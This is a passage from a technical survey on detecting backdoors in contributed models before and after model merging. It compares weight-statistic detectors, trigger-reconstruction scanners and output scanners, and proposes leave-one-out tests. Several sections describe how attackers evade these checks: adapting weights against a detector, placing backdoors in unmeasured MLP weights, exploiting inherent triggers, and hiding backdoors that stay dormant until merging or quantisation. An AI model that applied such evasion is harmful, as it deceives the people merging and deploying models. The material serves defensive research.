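The studies disagree about what the detectors respond to, which affects how far these results extend. Puertolas Merenciano's experiments found concentration informative, but not size. Lelle found the opposite, with AUCs of 0.98 or more for several norm statistics and 0.52 to 0.64 for direct measures of concentration. The choice of clean adapters may explain the disagreement. Lelle's were all trained for one task with one recipe, so even small differences in size stood out (the updates to the MLP matrices were about 2% to 3% larger in backdoored adapters). Puertolas Merenciano's clean adapters came from eight datasets, so their sizes probably varied for reasons unrelated to backdoors. A merge of models for different tasks is closer to Puertolas Merenciano's setup.

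Harmless differences between adapters can hide the effect of a backdoor even when the task stays the same. Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters, and the AUC of the best statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The main cause of variation was now the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. With one seed, the statistic stayed between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 0.00001) however many poisoned examples Lelle added, and with another it stayed between 6.23 and 6.42. The backdoors were more effective on the larger model and needed fewer poisoned examples. The best of 19 weight statistics caught only nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

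The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold Lelle set for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. The merging party can set a separate threshold for each rank, since the adapter's configuration file lists it. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic dropped to an AUC of 0.56 and four other statistics reached 1.00, but the test used only three clean and three backdoored adapters. With so few, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten by chance.

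Weight statistics can also flag adapters whose backdoor doesn't work. On the 1.5B model, Lelle's adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned training examples responded to the trigger no more often than a clean one, but their values of 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113 were all above the clean maximum of 1.052. The adapters with 15 poisoned examples averaged 1.079, less than those with 5 or 10, although the trigger worked on them about 30% of the time. PEFTGuard reports a similar result for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters classified other AdaLoRA adapters with 100% accuracy, although the backdoors had an average ASR of just 11%.

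Detecting a failed attack is useful, since somebody did tamper with the data. But it suggests that these detectors respond to unusual training data as much as to a working backdoor, and an honest supplier can have unusual data. A flag is therefore a good reason to test the model further, but it is weak evidence that the supplier tampered with it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have more direct evidence of the backdoor. For their Llama adapters, they took the strongest direction of the output matrix's update and listed the 20 vocabulary items it favours most. A fragment of the attacker's chosen output, "HACK", ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and about tenth when 3% was. At 1%, it was almost always missing from the list, as it was for clean adapters. The detector still flagged the adapters with 1% poisoning, so it must have picked up some other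 difference. The benchmark's description names the datasets behind the clean adapters but gives only the triggers and poisoning rates for the backdoored ones, so differences in the underlying data may have helped the detector.

Sun and colleagues found that PEFTGuard remained accurate under some changes to how adapters were trained. A classifier trained on adapters of rank 256 had an accuracy of 96% to 100% on ranks from 8 to 2,048. It was also at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA. On AdaLoRA, however, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0, which means it ranked every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. Whatever property it had learned to associate with backdoors in ordinary LoRA was instead associated with clean adapters in AdaLoRA.

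A new base model usually requires a new detector. PEFTGuard's classifier accepts only one input size, and the paper (Sun et al.) leaves open how well it works on unfamiliar base models. In Puertolas Merenciano's comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the weight statistics more than the backdoor did.

### Unseen attacks

Attacks absent from a detector's training data are a harder test. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on adapters with one type of trigger and tested it on adapters with other types, using a news-classification task. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage. Half the test adapters were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

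| Trigger in training | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98 | 54 | 54 | 64 |
| Rare words | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Sentence structure | 61 | 57 | 99 | 95 |
| Biblical style | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy was 64% or lower in 11 of the 12 combinations with an unseen trigger. The clean adapters were the same for all four attacks, and each classifier had recognised nearly all of them when tested on the trigger it was trained on. An accuracy of 50% therefore almost certainly means that the classifier labelled every adapter with the new backdoor as clean.

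The AUCs were better than the accuracies. The classifier trained on the fixed sentence had an accuracy of 64% on the biblical style but an AUC of 0.97, which means it ranked the adapters nearly correctly but its threshold was too high. A merging party with enough clean adapters could lower the threshold to just above their scores and catch many of these backdoors. That would help less with the classifier trained on rare words, whose AUCs on other triggers were only 0.66 to 0.72.

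Training on several attacks is a better remedy. With three types of trigger in training, accuracy on the fourth rose to between 90% and 95%. This result also required a training objective that groups adapters of the same class together, and averaging the weights of three classifiers. When the unseen trigger was a sentence structure, accuracy was 91% with the averaging and 68% without it.

A malicious supplier may also design a model to pass the detector. Sun's group simulated a supplier who could train a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and adjust the backdoored weights to evade it. In one setting, about 65% of the adapters passed. Their clean accuracy stayed at 97%, and their backdoors still worked on 79% of triggered inputs. Stronger adjustments got every adapter past PEFTGuard but cut the attack success rate to less than half, which is why Sun's group calls the detector robust. However,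 a supplier could choose the milder setting. Puertolas Merenciano's group assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to its detector and lists this as a limitation.

A supplier can also evade a detector by putting the backdoor in weights it doesn't measure. Puertolas Merenciano's detector uses only attention matrices, so it would have nothing to measure in an adapter that changed only MLP matrices. Lelle found that the backdoor in one Qwen adapter depended mostly on the MLP. Replacing the output of a single type of MLP matrix in four middle-to-late layers with that of a clean adapter reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%.

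None of the three detectors has been tested on BadMerging or LoBAM, the attacks that survive merging best. The detectors also cannot find the weakness that inherent triggers exploit, because it is in the base weights, which are subtracted to get the task vector. If the attacker doesn't also train the supplied model to respond to the trigger, the task vector contains no backdoor to detect.

### The LoBAM plots

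Yin and colleagues examined the weights of LoBAM models using plots instead of a detector. They took 60 benign and 20 malicious models, fine-tuned on various datasets, and applied t-SNE to the weights of each layer. This method represents each model as a point, here in three dimensions, and tries to keep similar models close together. The malicious models were mixed in with the benign ones in every layer, which Yin and colleagues call compelling evidence that LoBAM evades detection.

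That conclusion goes too far, because t-SNE has no information about which models are malicious. It uses the overall distances between models, which depend mostly on their largest differences. Suppose two numbers describe each model. One depends on the task and varies between −10 and 10, while the other is 0 for clean models and 0.1 for malicious ones. A t-SNE plot would place models with similar tasks near each other, with the malicious ones scattered among them. A classifier trained on labelled examples could use only the second number and classify every model correctly.

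Some of the evidence from adapters fits this explanation. Sun's group published t-SNE plots of adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, in which clean and backdoored adapters separated to some extent. All the RoBERTa adapters in their benchmark classify film reviews, so there are no differences between tasks to hide the backdoor.

A trained detector that failed on new LoBAM models would be stronger evidence, because training would have used the labels to search for any difference the detector could represent. Even that would be inconclusive, because the result depends on which measures the detector uses. In Lelle's first experiment, a detector limited to measures of concentration would have failed on the same adapters where one that used norms would have succeeded. Yin and colleagues report no trained detector on the weights, so whether one could recognise LoBAM remains unknown.

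### Comparing contributed models with one another

Someone merging models without a labelled collection might compare the contributed models with each other and reject any outlier. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on their own data and a server repeatedly combines their updates. The server can measure the distance or cosine similarity between updates and discard those that differ from most of the others. This relies on honest participants producing similar updates, which they tend to do when everyone is training for the same task.

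A merge of six models for six tasks has no cluster of normal models from which to measure an outlier, because every model is about equally far from all the others. Task vectors of length 1 would be about 0.95 apart at the similarity that Pawlak's group measured for the same task, but about 1.38 apart at the average similarity that Zhang's group measured for different tasks, close to the 1.41 of perpendicular vectors. A rule that rejects the most unusual model may also remove the one with a skill that none of the others has, which is often the reason for including it.

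The norm (length) of the task vector is easier to compare but depends heavily on the training recipe. Yin and colleagues measured a benign model at a distance of about 62 from the base model. An upper limit somewhat above 62 would have caught the fully fine-tuned BadMerging models, which were more than twice as far from the base model, but not those made with LoRA. It would also have missed LoBAM, which was at 57 in a version strong enough for the attack to work. In a merge mostly of adapters, the largest norm might come from an honest supplier who fine-tuned the whole model. A limit on the norm still helps because it restricts how far a malicious supplier can amplify a backdoor. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a distance threshold might detect stronger versions of LoBAM.

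When the tasks differ, unexpected similarity between task vectors may be more informative than distance. Task vectors for unrelated tasks should be nearly perpendicular, so a pair with clearly higher similarity is worth inspecting. The suppliers may have shared some training data, or they may both have exploited the same weakness in the base model, since BadMerging's backdoor vectors strongly resemble one another. The clean parts of the two task vectors would hide some of that resemblance, and none of these studies tested such a check.

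The best reference is a clean model trained for the same task, with the same base model, rank and recipe. The merging party can train one itself if it has suitable data and the supplier discloses the recipe. Disclosing the random seed would also help, because much of the variation in Lelle's 7B adapters came from the seed. A malicious supplier could misreport any of these details, but the merging party can check the rank directly. If a model differs greatly from one trained with its stated recipe, the merging party can ask the supplier to explain why.

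## Screening by running each contributed model

When a model has an unusual task vector, the natural next test is to run the model. The merging party does not know the trigger, so most detectors that run the model try many changes to its inputs and look for one that affects the answers far more than it should.

### Reconstructing a trigger

For each class in an image classifier, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of other classes to that class. Making a clean model mistake cats, ships and roses for lorries normally takes a large change to each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor that targets "lorry".

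The patch consists of a pattern and a mask. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original picture:

changed picture = (1 − mask) × picture + mask × pattern

An optimiser adjusts both to minimise

classification error for the chosen class + λ × sum of the mask values

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The final sum of the mask values is the size of the reconstructed trigger. The search requires the model's weights and a small set of clean pictures.

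Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class has an abnormally small trigger. It finds the median size, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags the model if a class has a trigger smaller than the median and an index above 2. The table shows this calculation for five made-up sizes.

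| Class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 80 | 95 | 100 | 110 | 30 |
| Distance from the median (95) | 15 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| Anomaly index | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Sorted from smallest to largest, the distances are 0, 5, 15, 15 and 65, so the MAD is 15 and the denominator is 22.2. Class E has an index of 65/22.2 = 2.9, so Neural Cleanse flags the model. It would not have flagged the model using the ordinary mean and standard deviation, because E's value inflates the standard deviation and lowers its index to 1.9.

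MM-BD, from 2023, works without pictures or assumptions about what the trigger looks like. For each class, it starts from random inputs and adjusts them to maximize the margin between the model's score for that class and its highest score for any other class. Backdoor training tends to make this margin unusually large for the attacker's class. MM-BD compares the largest margin with the others and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a margin that large in a clean model. It flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05.

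Scale-Up, also from 2023, checks inputs instead of models. It multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Ordinary predictions tend to change as the image gets distorted, while a trigger often keeps working. It only helps once somebody uses the trigger, so it can protect a deployed model but cannot screen one in advance.

### Results on BadMerging and LoBAM

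Zhang and colleagues tested all three methods against BadMerging, an attack they designed to survive merging. The table shows the Neural Cleanse index when the malicious supplier provided the CIFAR100 model and when it provided the ImageNet100 model.

| Model tested | Supplier's task | Clean | Own-task attack | Other-task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed | CIFAR100 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
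| Contributed | ImageNet100 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| Merged | CIFAR100 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| Merged | ImageNet100 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 |

The eight backdoored models had an average index of 1.2, and none reached the threshold of 2. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because one clean model had an index of 1.48, higher than five of the eight backdoored ones. MM-BD did no better, with p-values between 0.34 and 0.72 for backdoored models and between 0.28 and 0.80 for clean ones, so the most suspicious of the twelve models by this measure was clean.

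These are small samples. A detector that caught half of all malicious contributed models would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The overlap between the clean and backdoored values is stronger evidence that these methods do not detect BadMerging than the number of misses is.

Zhang's group ran Scale-Up on the merged model, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean images. It caught between 39% and 73% of the triggered images, or 56.5% on average, but the false alarms make it hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 images carry the trigger, Scale-Up would flag about 57 of them along with 990 clean ones. It might still be useful in an investigation, since even a few captured images could reveal what the trigger looks like.

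Yin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and Scale-Up on models merged with LoBAM, the attack that uses LoRA. The Neural Cleanse index ranged from 0.83 to 1.57 across three combinations of tasks, much as it did for BadMerging. The Scale-Up scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.64, all below the detection threshold of 0.9. Yin and colleagues did not include a clean merged model for comparison in either test. They did not run either method on the contributed models, so LoBAM has not been tested against this kind of screening before merging.

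### Why Neural Cleanse misses these attacks

BadMerging exploits a weakness already in the base model (an inherent trigger), which may be why the attacker's class does not stand out. Neural Cleanse compares the classes within one model, so the attacker's class looks ordinary if small patches can push the model towards almost any class. Suppose the trigger for class E in the example still has size 30, but those for the other classes have sizes 35, 38, 42 and 50. The median is now 38 and the MAD is 4, so E's index falls from 2.9 to 1.3.

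Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the weakness is large. They merged five honest models, none of them a CIFAR100 model, and applied the attacker's trigger to CIFAR100 pictures. The merged model assigned 96% to 98% of the pictures to the attacker's class, depending on the merging method. Triggers aimed at an honest supplier's task worked on 49% to 64% of pictures. The weakness also extends to many classes, since a single malicious model could carry 15 backdoors for different classes with an average attack success rate of 96.5%.

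This explanation fits the merged models better than the contributed ones. Fine-tuning on CIFAR100 largely hides the weakness on that task, so a clean CIFAR100 model hardly responds to the trigger, while a full BadMerging model does respond. The two should therefore be easy to tell apart, but Neural Cleanse gave the malicious CIFAR100 model in the own-task attack a lower index than the clean one. The explanation can still hold if the clean model is vulnerable to other small patches, because Neural Cleanse searches for new patches in every model. The size of each class's reconstructed trigger would help settle this, but Zhang's group published only the indices.

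Under the flagging rule, no trigger can be small enough to reach an index of 2 if the MAD is more than about a third of the median. A trigger cannot be smaller than zero, so the highest possible index for a small trigger is the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. A merging party that uses Neural Cleanse should look at the trigger sizes as well as the index.

In an other-task attack, a detector can miss the backdoor simply because it never checks the target class. If the merging party screens a malicious CIFAR100 model only on the 100 classes of CIFAR100, Neural Cleanse never reconstructs a trigger for "stop sign". MM-BD has the same gap because it also works through a list of classes. This gap cannot explain the failures in the table, because Zhang's group ran both detectors on the classes of the task under attack.

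It also takes a lot of computation. The six tasks in their main experiments have 783 classes in total, so screening all six contributed models on every class would take 4,698 searches, compared with 783 if each model were screened only on its own task. The extra searches would let the merging party compare the size of the reconstructed trigger for any one class across the base model and all the contributed models. A class that is much easier to reach in one contributed model than in the others would deserve attention even if it looked ordinary within that model. Neither Zhang's group nor Yin's group tried this.

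### From images to text

Reconstructing triggers is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An optimiser can change a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but there is no halfway point between two words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens. The attacker's intended output is also unknown, and a language model can produce any text, whereas an image classifier has a list of classes to try. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that when a search has to find both the trigger and the output, the objective swings so erratically that the search often fails to settle on either.

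A word can strongly affect a model's output without being a backdoor trigger. In an example from *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), adding "magnificent" to a review correctly pushes a model that classifies reviews towards "positive". The paper's detector excludes such words from its search. The detector also needs clean prompts for each response the attacker might want, which is feasible for a model with a few possible answers but not for a general assistant.

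### Probing adapters with candidate triggers

If the model has only a few possible answers, the merging party can try a list of likely triggers instead of searching for one. Lelle did this with the adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a prompt-injection filter. The merging party can guess from the declared task that an attacker would want the filter to label an injection as harmless.

The list has 21 short phrases, or probes. One is the actual trigger, a citation of an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards). Five others cite different RFCs, and five cite other technical standards. The last ten are five rare phrases and five claims of authority. The detector puts each probe in front of every injection in a test set of 60 and records the share that the filter lets through. That takes 1,260 short runs for each adapter. It then computes two statistics:

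- The mean rate, which is the average share over all the probes.
- The gap, which is the highest share for any single probe minus the mean rate.

The gap is large when one probe works much better than the rest, and the mean rises when many work. In an adapter with a fully effective backdoor, the best probe let through every injection and the mean was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02 and a mean close to zero. The detector flags an adapter if either statistic exceeds its highest value among four clean adapters, which put the thresholds at about 0.025 for the gap and 0.008 for the mean.

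Someone merging models in practice would not have the trigger on their list, so Lelle repeated the test with shorter lists. The table shows how many of 30 backdoored adapters each statistic detected without flagging any of the four clean ones.

| Probes | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 | 26 |

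Leaving out the exact trigger made no difference because the backdoor responded to almost any RFC citation. Without those citations, the detector missed only adapters with weak backdoors, which were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. On this model, the weight statistic from the same study caught all the adapters that the probes missed.

The probes transferred to other base models better than the weight statistics did. With the thresholds unchanged, the detector correctly classified all seven adapters tested on Qwen 2.5 7B and all four on Llama 3.2 1B. It also did not flag an adapter whose poisoned training had produced no working backdoor, although the weight statistic did. But the tests included only one clean adapter for each of these base models, which is too few to estimate how often the detector would flag an honest supplier.

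Results were much worse for a second trigger, a longer phrase made of common words that claimed an administrator's approval and worked on 67% to 90% of injections. When the list included the phrase and close variants, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.83. Without them, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The mean did slightly better, putting two of the three above the threshold and the third right on it. The list still contained general claims of authority, so probes with a similar meaning were not close enough to set off the backdoor.

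The clean adapter's gap of 0.029 is above the threshold of 0.025, so the detector would have flagged it. With 60 injections in the test set, that gap means two of them got past the filter after a single probe. More probes can make such false flags more likely, because each one gives a clean adapter another chance to make a couple of mistakes. The merging party should therefore set the threshold again whenever it adds probes, using as many clean adapters as it can.

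It is also hard to tell in advance which probes will be close to a trigger. Lelle trained Qwen and Llama adapters on the same RFC citation, but Qwen learned to respond to "RFC" and Llama to "per", the first word of the phrase. On Llama, a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time. The 1.5B detector would have worked on Llama even without RFC citations among its probes, but only because several other probes happened to begin with "per".

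An automatic search may reduce this dependence on guesswork. In a small trial, Lelle started with 64 random six-token prefixes and changed one token at a time, keeping the changes that moved the filter's answer furthest towards "harmless". The final scores separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. Lelle describes the backdoored adapters as the easiest cases, with fully effective backdoors. However, each had only 15 poisoned examples, and similar adapters in the main experiment responded to the trigger only about 31% of the time. The result is therefore more promising than Lelle suggests, although chance would separate the six adapters this way one time in 20.

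### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Language models write one token at a time, and backdoor training teaches the model a fixed output sequence. BAIT relies on the assumption that the model, given the first token of this sequence, will complete the rest even when the trigger is absent.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* describes how BAIT works. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several unrelated, harmless prompts. For each token, it looks for a continuation that is likely after all the prompts. Suppose the attacker's output is "Visit our new site". If the reply begins with "Visit", the next word might be "our" with probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 after three different questions, an average of 0.96. If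 the reply begins with "The", the next word depends on the question, so no single word has a high average. BAIT extends the promising sequences token by token and reports the most consistent one.

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, BAIT flags a model if its Q-score, a measure of consistency, exceeds 0.9. The scanner needs the probabilities of possible next tokens but not the weights, and the TrojAI tests included three OpenAI models available only through an online service. A merging party has the weights, so it can compute these probabilities itself. Computation is a larger obstacle than access, since with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone takes about 2.6 million predictions for each contributed model.

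BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. That is the strongest result of these language-model scanners, but a merging party also needs to know how many honest models score above 0.9, which an AUC does not show.

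Some honest models may well complete the same sentence whatever the prompt, for example because a supplier trained them to open every refusal with it. BAIT returns the text it found, so somebody can read it and judge whether it is a harmless stock phrase or an advertisement, a false claim or a dangerous command. The text is more useful for this than a score computed from the weights.

BAIT depends on the attacker wanting one fixed text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT failed to flag a backdoored model whose harmful answers varied with the request. BAIT would probably also miss the backdoor in Lelle's filters, where the attacker's output is a single word that the filter also gives correctly for harmless inputs.

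In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than particular words. BAIT either found no suspicious output in models with this backdoor or returned text unrelated to the attack. It did not flag the clean models used for comparison. BAIT does not look for triggers, so an unusual trigger should not by itself cause it to fail. The failure suggests that the first token of the attacker's output is not always enough to make the model produce the rest.

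### Looking for memorised triggers

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, from 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It lets the model generate text without a prompt, since fragments of the poisoned examples may appear. It then collects recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals, which anyone merging the model has. Unlike BAIT, the scanner can look for a trigger without assuming what the attacker wants the model to write.

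*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context. It does not guarantee detection, so a scan that finds nothing does not show that a model is clean.

An independent test illustrates the difficulty with variable triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. The test covered only the first step of Microsoft's method, on a single model, with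 the kind of trigger the scanner is least suited to. A fixed phrase repeated throughout the training data should be easier for a model to memorise.

Generating more text would help somewhat. At a rate of one relevant text in 512, a merging party would need to generate about 5,000 texts to see ten relevant ones, which is practical for a small number of models. But those ten might share no phrase, and the scanner relies on repetition to find its candidates.

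Other researchers look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes experiments with simple classifiers trained on the activations of language models with known backdoors. These classifiers detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. Like Scale-Up, however, they can detect nothing until the trigger appears in an input, so the method is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to deciding whether to accept one.

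None of these tests of language-model scanners used a backdoor built to survive merging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BadMerging could extend to models that generate text, but leave this for future work. An injected backdoor should be easier to find before merging, because the contributed model still has it at full strength. But screening each contribution separately cannot find harmful behaviour that appears only after merging.

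## Testing the merged model as well as its parts

Even if every contributed model passes screening, the merged model may not be safe, because its weights differ from all of theirs. In the example with three weights, supplier A's model has the weights 1.6, 2.0 and −1.1, B's has 1.0, 1.5 and −0.8, and C's has 0.8, 2.1 and −0.1. The merged model has 1.2, 1.8 and −0.5, a combination the merging party has not tested.

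Tests at the first three points are not enough to predict how the merged model will behave, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. A classifier gives the same answer over a range of weights and then switches to a different answer. Each layer also works on the output of the layer before it, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Two changes that are harmless separately can therefore still have an effect together.

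Testing the merged model matters even without an attacker. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two base models with its instruction-tuned version, in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the share of base weights rose, and levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. The paper concludes that any merge of a base model with its instruction-tuned version is at least as safe as the base model. The measurements support this for those models and tests, but "any" is too strong, because the paper infers the safety of every mixture from the safety of one of the two models being mixed.

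Studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced models that pass individual checks and misbehave once merged, in some cases with only one malicious supplier.

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in image classifiers, text classifiers and language models. According to their conference slides, the usual advice until then was to check the contributed models before merging. They found that even the best-informed detectors failed to identify anomalies at that stage. They therefore recommend checking the safety of the merged model and carrying out security audits throughout the merging process.

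### Defences applied before merging

In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several defences on a contributed language model whose backdoor is dormant until the model is merged. The contributed model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but the merged model complies when the trigger is present.

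Two backdoor detectors performed much better on the merged model than on the contributed model before merging. BEAT joins a suspicious input to a harmful request and measures how far the model's response shifts. ConfGuard looks for runs of tokens that the model generates with unusually high confidence. Across three base models, BEAT's AUC was 0.50 to 0.57 on the contributed model, close to guessing, and 0.94 to 1.00 on the merged one. ConfGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0 to between 0.78 and 0.87.

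Both detectors received inputs that contained the trigger, so the results on the merged model are better evidence about monitoring a deployed model than about testing one before release. The failures on the contributed model are more informative, because even someone who knew the trigger would have learned nothing from running these detectors on that model alone.

Repairing the contributed model before merging worked better than trying to detect the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tried three treatments:

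- Pruning set the smallest tenth of the weights in each layer to zero.
- Fine-tuning trained the model for one pass over 200 examples of safe responses.
- CROW, a repair method from 2025, trained the model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer under small disturbances.

The table shows the ASR in per cent on harmful requests that contain the trigger, for the contributed model alone and after merging it with one other model.

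| Treatment before merging | Contributed model | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 96 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| CROW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pruning and CROW brought the ASR to zero under all three merging methods. With 120 test requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The experiment's narrow scope adds more uncertainty, because it used a single pair of models and a backdoor not designed to withstand pruning. A merging party would also have to treat every contributed model, since it does not know which one has a backdoor.

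Fine-tuning exposed the backdoor in the single model without removing it. The merging party would probably not have noticed, because the fine-tuned model still refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger. Without any treatment before merging, the merged model also refused all such requests, but with fine-tuning it complied with 8% of them under task arithmetic, 33% under DARE and 63% under TIES. Fine-tuning meant to repair one model had made the merged model less safe, and only a test of the merged model would reveal this.

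Fine-tuning does not reliably expose a backdoor either. In a Llama model with the same kind of backdoor, training on 1,000 general instructions at a tenth of the learning rate left it dormant. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, activated it. The quantised model complied with 92% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it.

The second figure suggests a simple check. A merging party could quantise each contributed model and repeat its ordinary safety tests, without knowing the trigger. It would have to quantise a clean model in the same way for comparison, since lower precision can weaken a clean model's refusals too. Chen's group did not test quantisation as a detector.

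Their own recommendation is to look for backdoors and repair them both before and after merging.

### Weighting models by their individual safety

Some merging methods try to make the merged model safer by adjusting each contributed model's coefficient. The simplest version would score each model on harmful requests and give the worse ones smaller coefficients. If three models comply with 2%, 3% and 40% of the requests, the third gets a small coefficient. But if all three comply with 2%, each gets the same coefficient and the result is an ordinary average. A larger test set would not help, because each model is in fact safe when it runs alone.

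In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Safety-Aware Merging, a more elaborate method that finds the coefficients by optimising an objective that includes safety data. When they applied it to two models that were dangerous only in combination, it gave one model nearly all the weight and the other almost none. They consider this a failure and attribute it to the models being safe individually but losing that safety when merged.

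This is more a failure of merging than of safety, because the result is close to a single model that behaves well by itself. It lacks the other model's skill, which was the reason for merging. The collapse might serve as a warning, because an optimiser may settle on one model when every real mixture it tried was unsafe. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable run on two unmodified models, so it is unclear how often merges of such models collapse in the same way.

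### A test plan for the merge

The merging party can cover the most important points with a fairly small number of tests:

- Test the actual merge, made with the method and coefficients that it will deploy.
- If a test gives a worrying result, build each merge with one model left out and repeat that test on all of them.
- Test again whenever a coefficient changes, or a model joins, leaves or receives an update.

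The first test should use the exact file that will be deployed. DARE drops entries at random, so running the same recipe twice gives two different models unless the random seed is fixed. If the merging party plans to quantise the merged model, it should test the quantised version.

Testers can measure accuracy on every task, send harmful requests without a trigger, try lists of candidate triggers and run the scanners for language models. Testing the merged model applies these tools to the right weights, but they keep their weaknesses. Neural Cleanse and Scale-Up, for example, were of little use on merges that included a BadMerging model.

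Testing every possible combination is impractical for all but the smallest merges. Ten models can be combined into 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 different merges of two or more. Testing only the full merge and the ten merges that each leave out one model reduces this to 11. Building these takes little compute, and repeating only the test that raised the suspicion keeps the evaluation manageable.

Using whole-model leave-one-out merges to trace a backdoor follows from the arithmetic of merging, but there seem to be no published experiments that measure how well it works.

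With task arithmetic, the merging party can leave out a model by subtracting its coefficient times its task vector from the merged weights and changing nothing else. Averaging needs more care, because going from four models to three normally raises each coefficient from 0.25 to 0.33. Chen's group found that their backdoor had an ASR of 17% in an average of four models and 88% in an average of three. Leaving out an honest model could therefore make the behaviour much stronger, and an investigator might conclude that the honest model had been suppressing it. For a leave-one-out test, the remaining models' coefficients should stay at 0.25, with the base model given the left-out model's 0.25.

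With TIES, fixing the coefficients is not enough to isolate the effect of one model. On the third weight of the earlier example, TIES averages B's 0.2 and C's 0.9 to get 0.55. Without B, only C's 0.9 has the chosen sign, so C's change reaches the merged model at full size. A shift in behaviour after removing B may therefore come from C. The merging party can reduce this problem by recording which entries TIES kept in the full merge and the number it divided by at each weight, then reusing both when leaving a model out.

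These fixed merges are for diagnosis. If the merging party permanently drops a model and recalculates the coefficients, it has a new merge and has to test that too. The figures of 17% and 88% show how much removing one model from an average can change the result.

### What leave-one-out merges can attribute

Suppose a merge of models A, B, C and D gives unacceptable answers to 40 of 100 test requests, compared with 2 for the base model. The table shows made-up results for three possible causes.

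| Merge tested | C is the only cause | B and C are both needed | Either B or C is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Without A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Without B | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Without C | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Without D | 40 | 40 | 40 |
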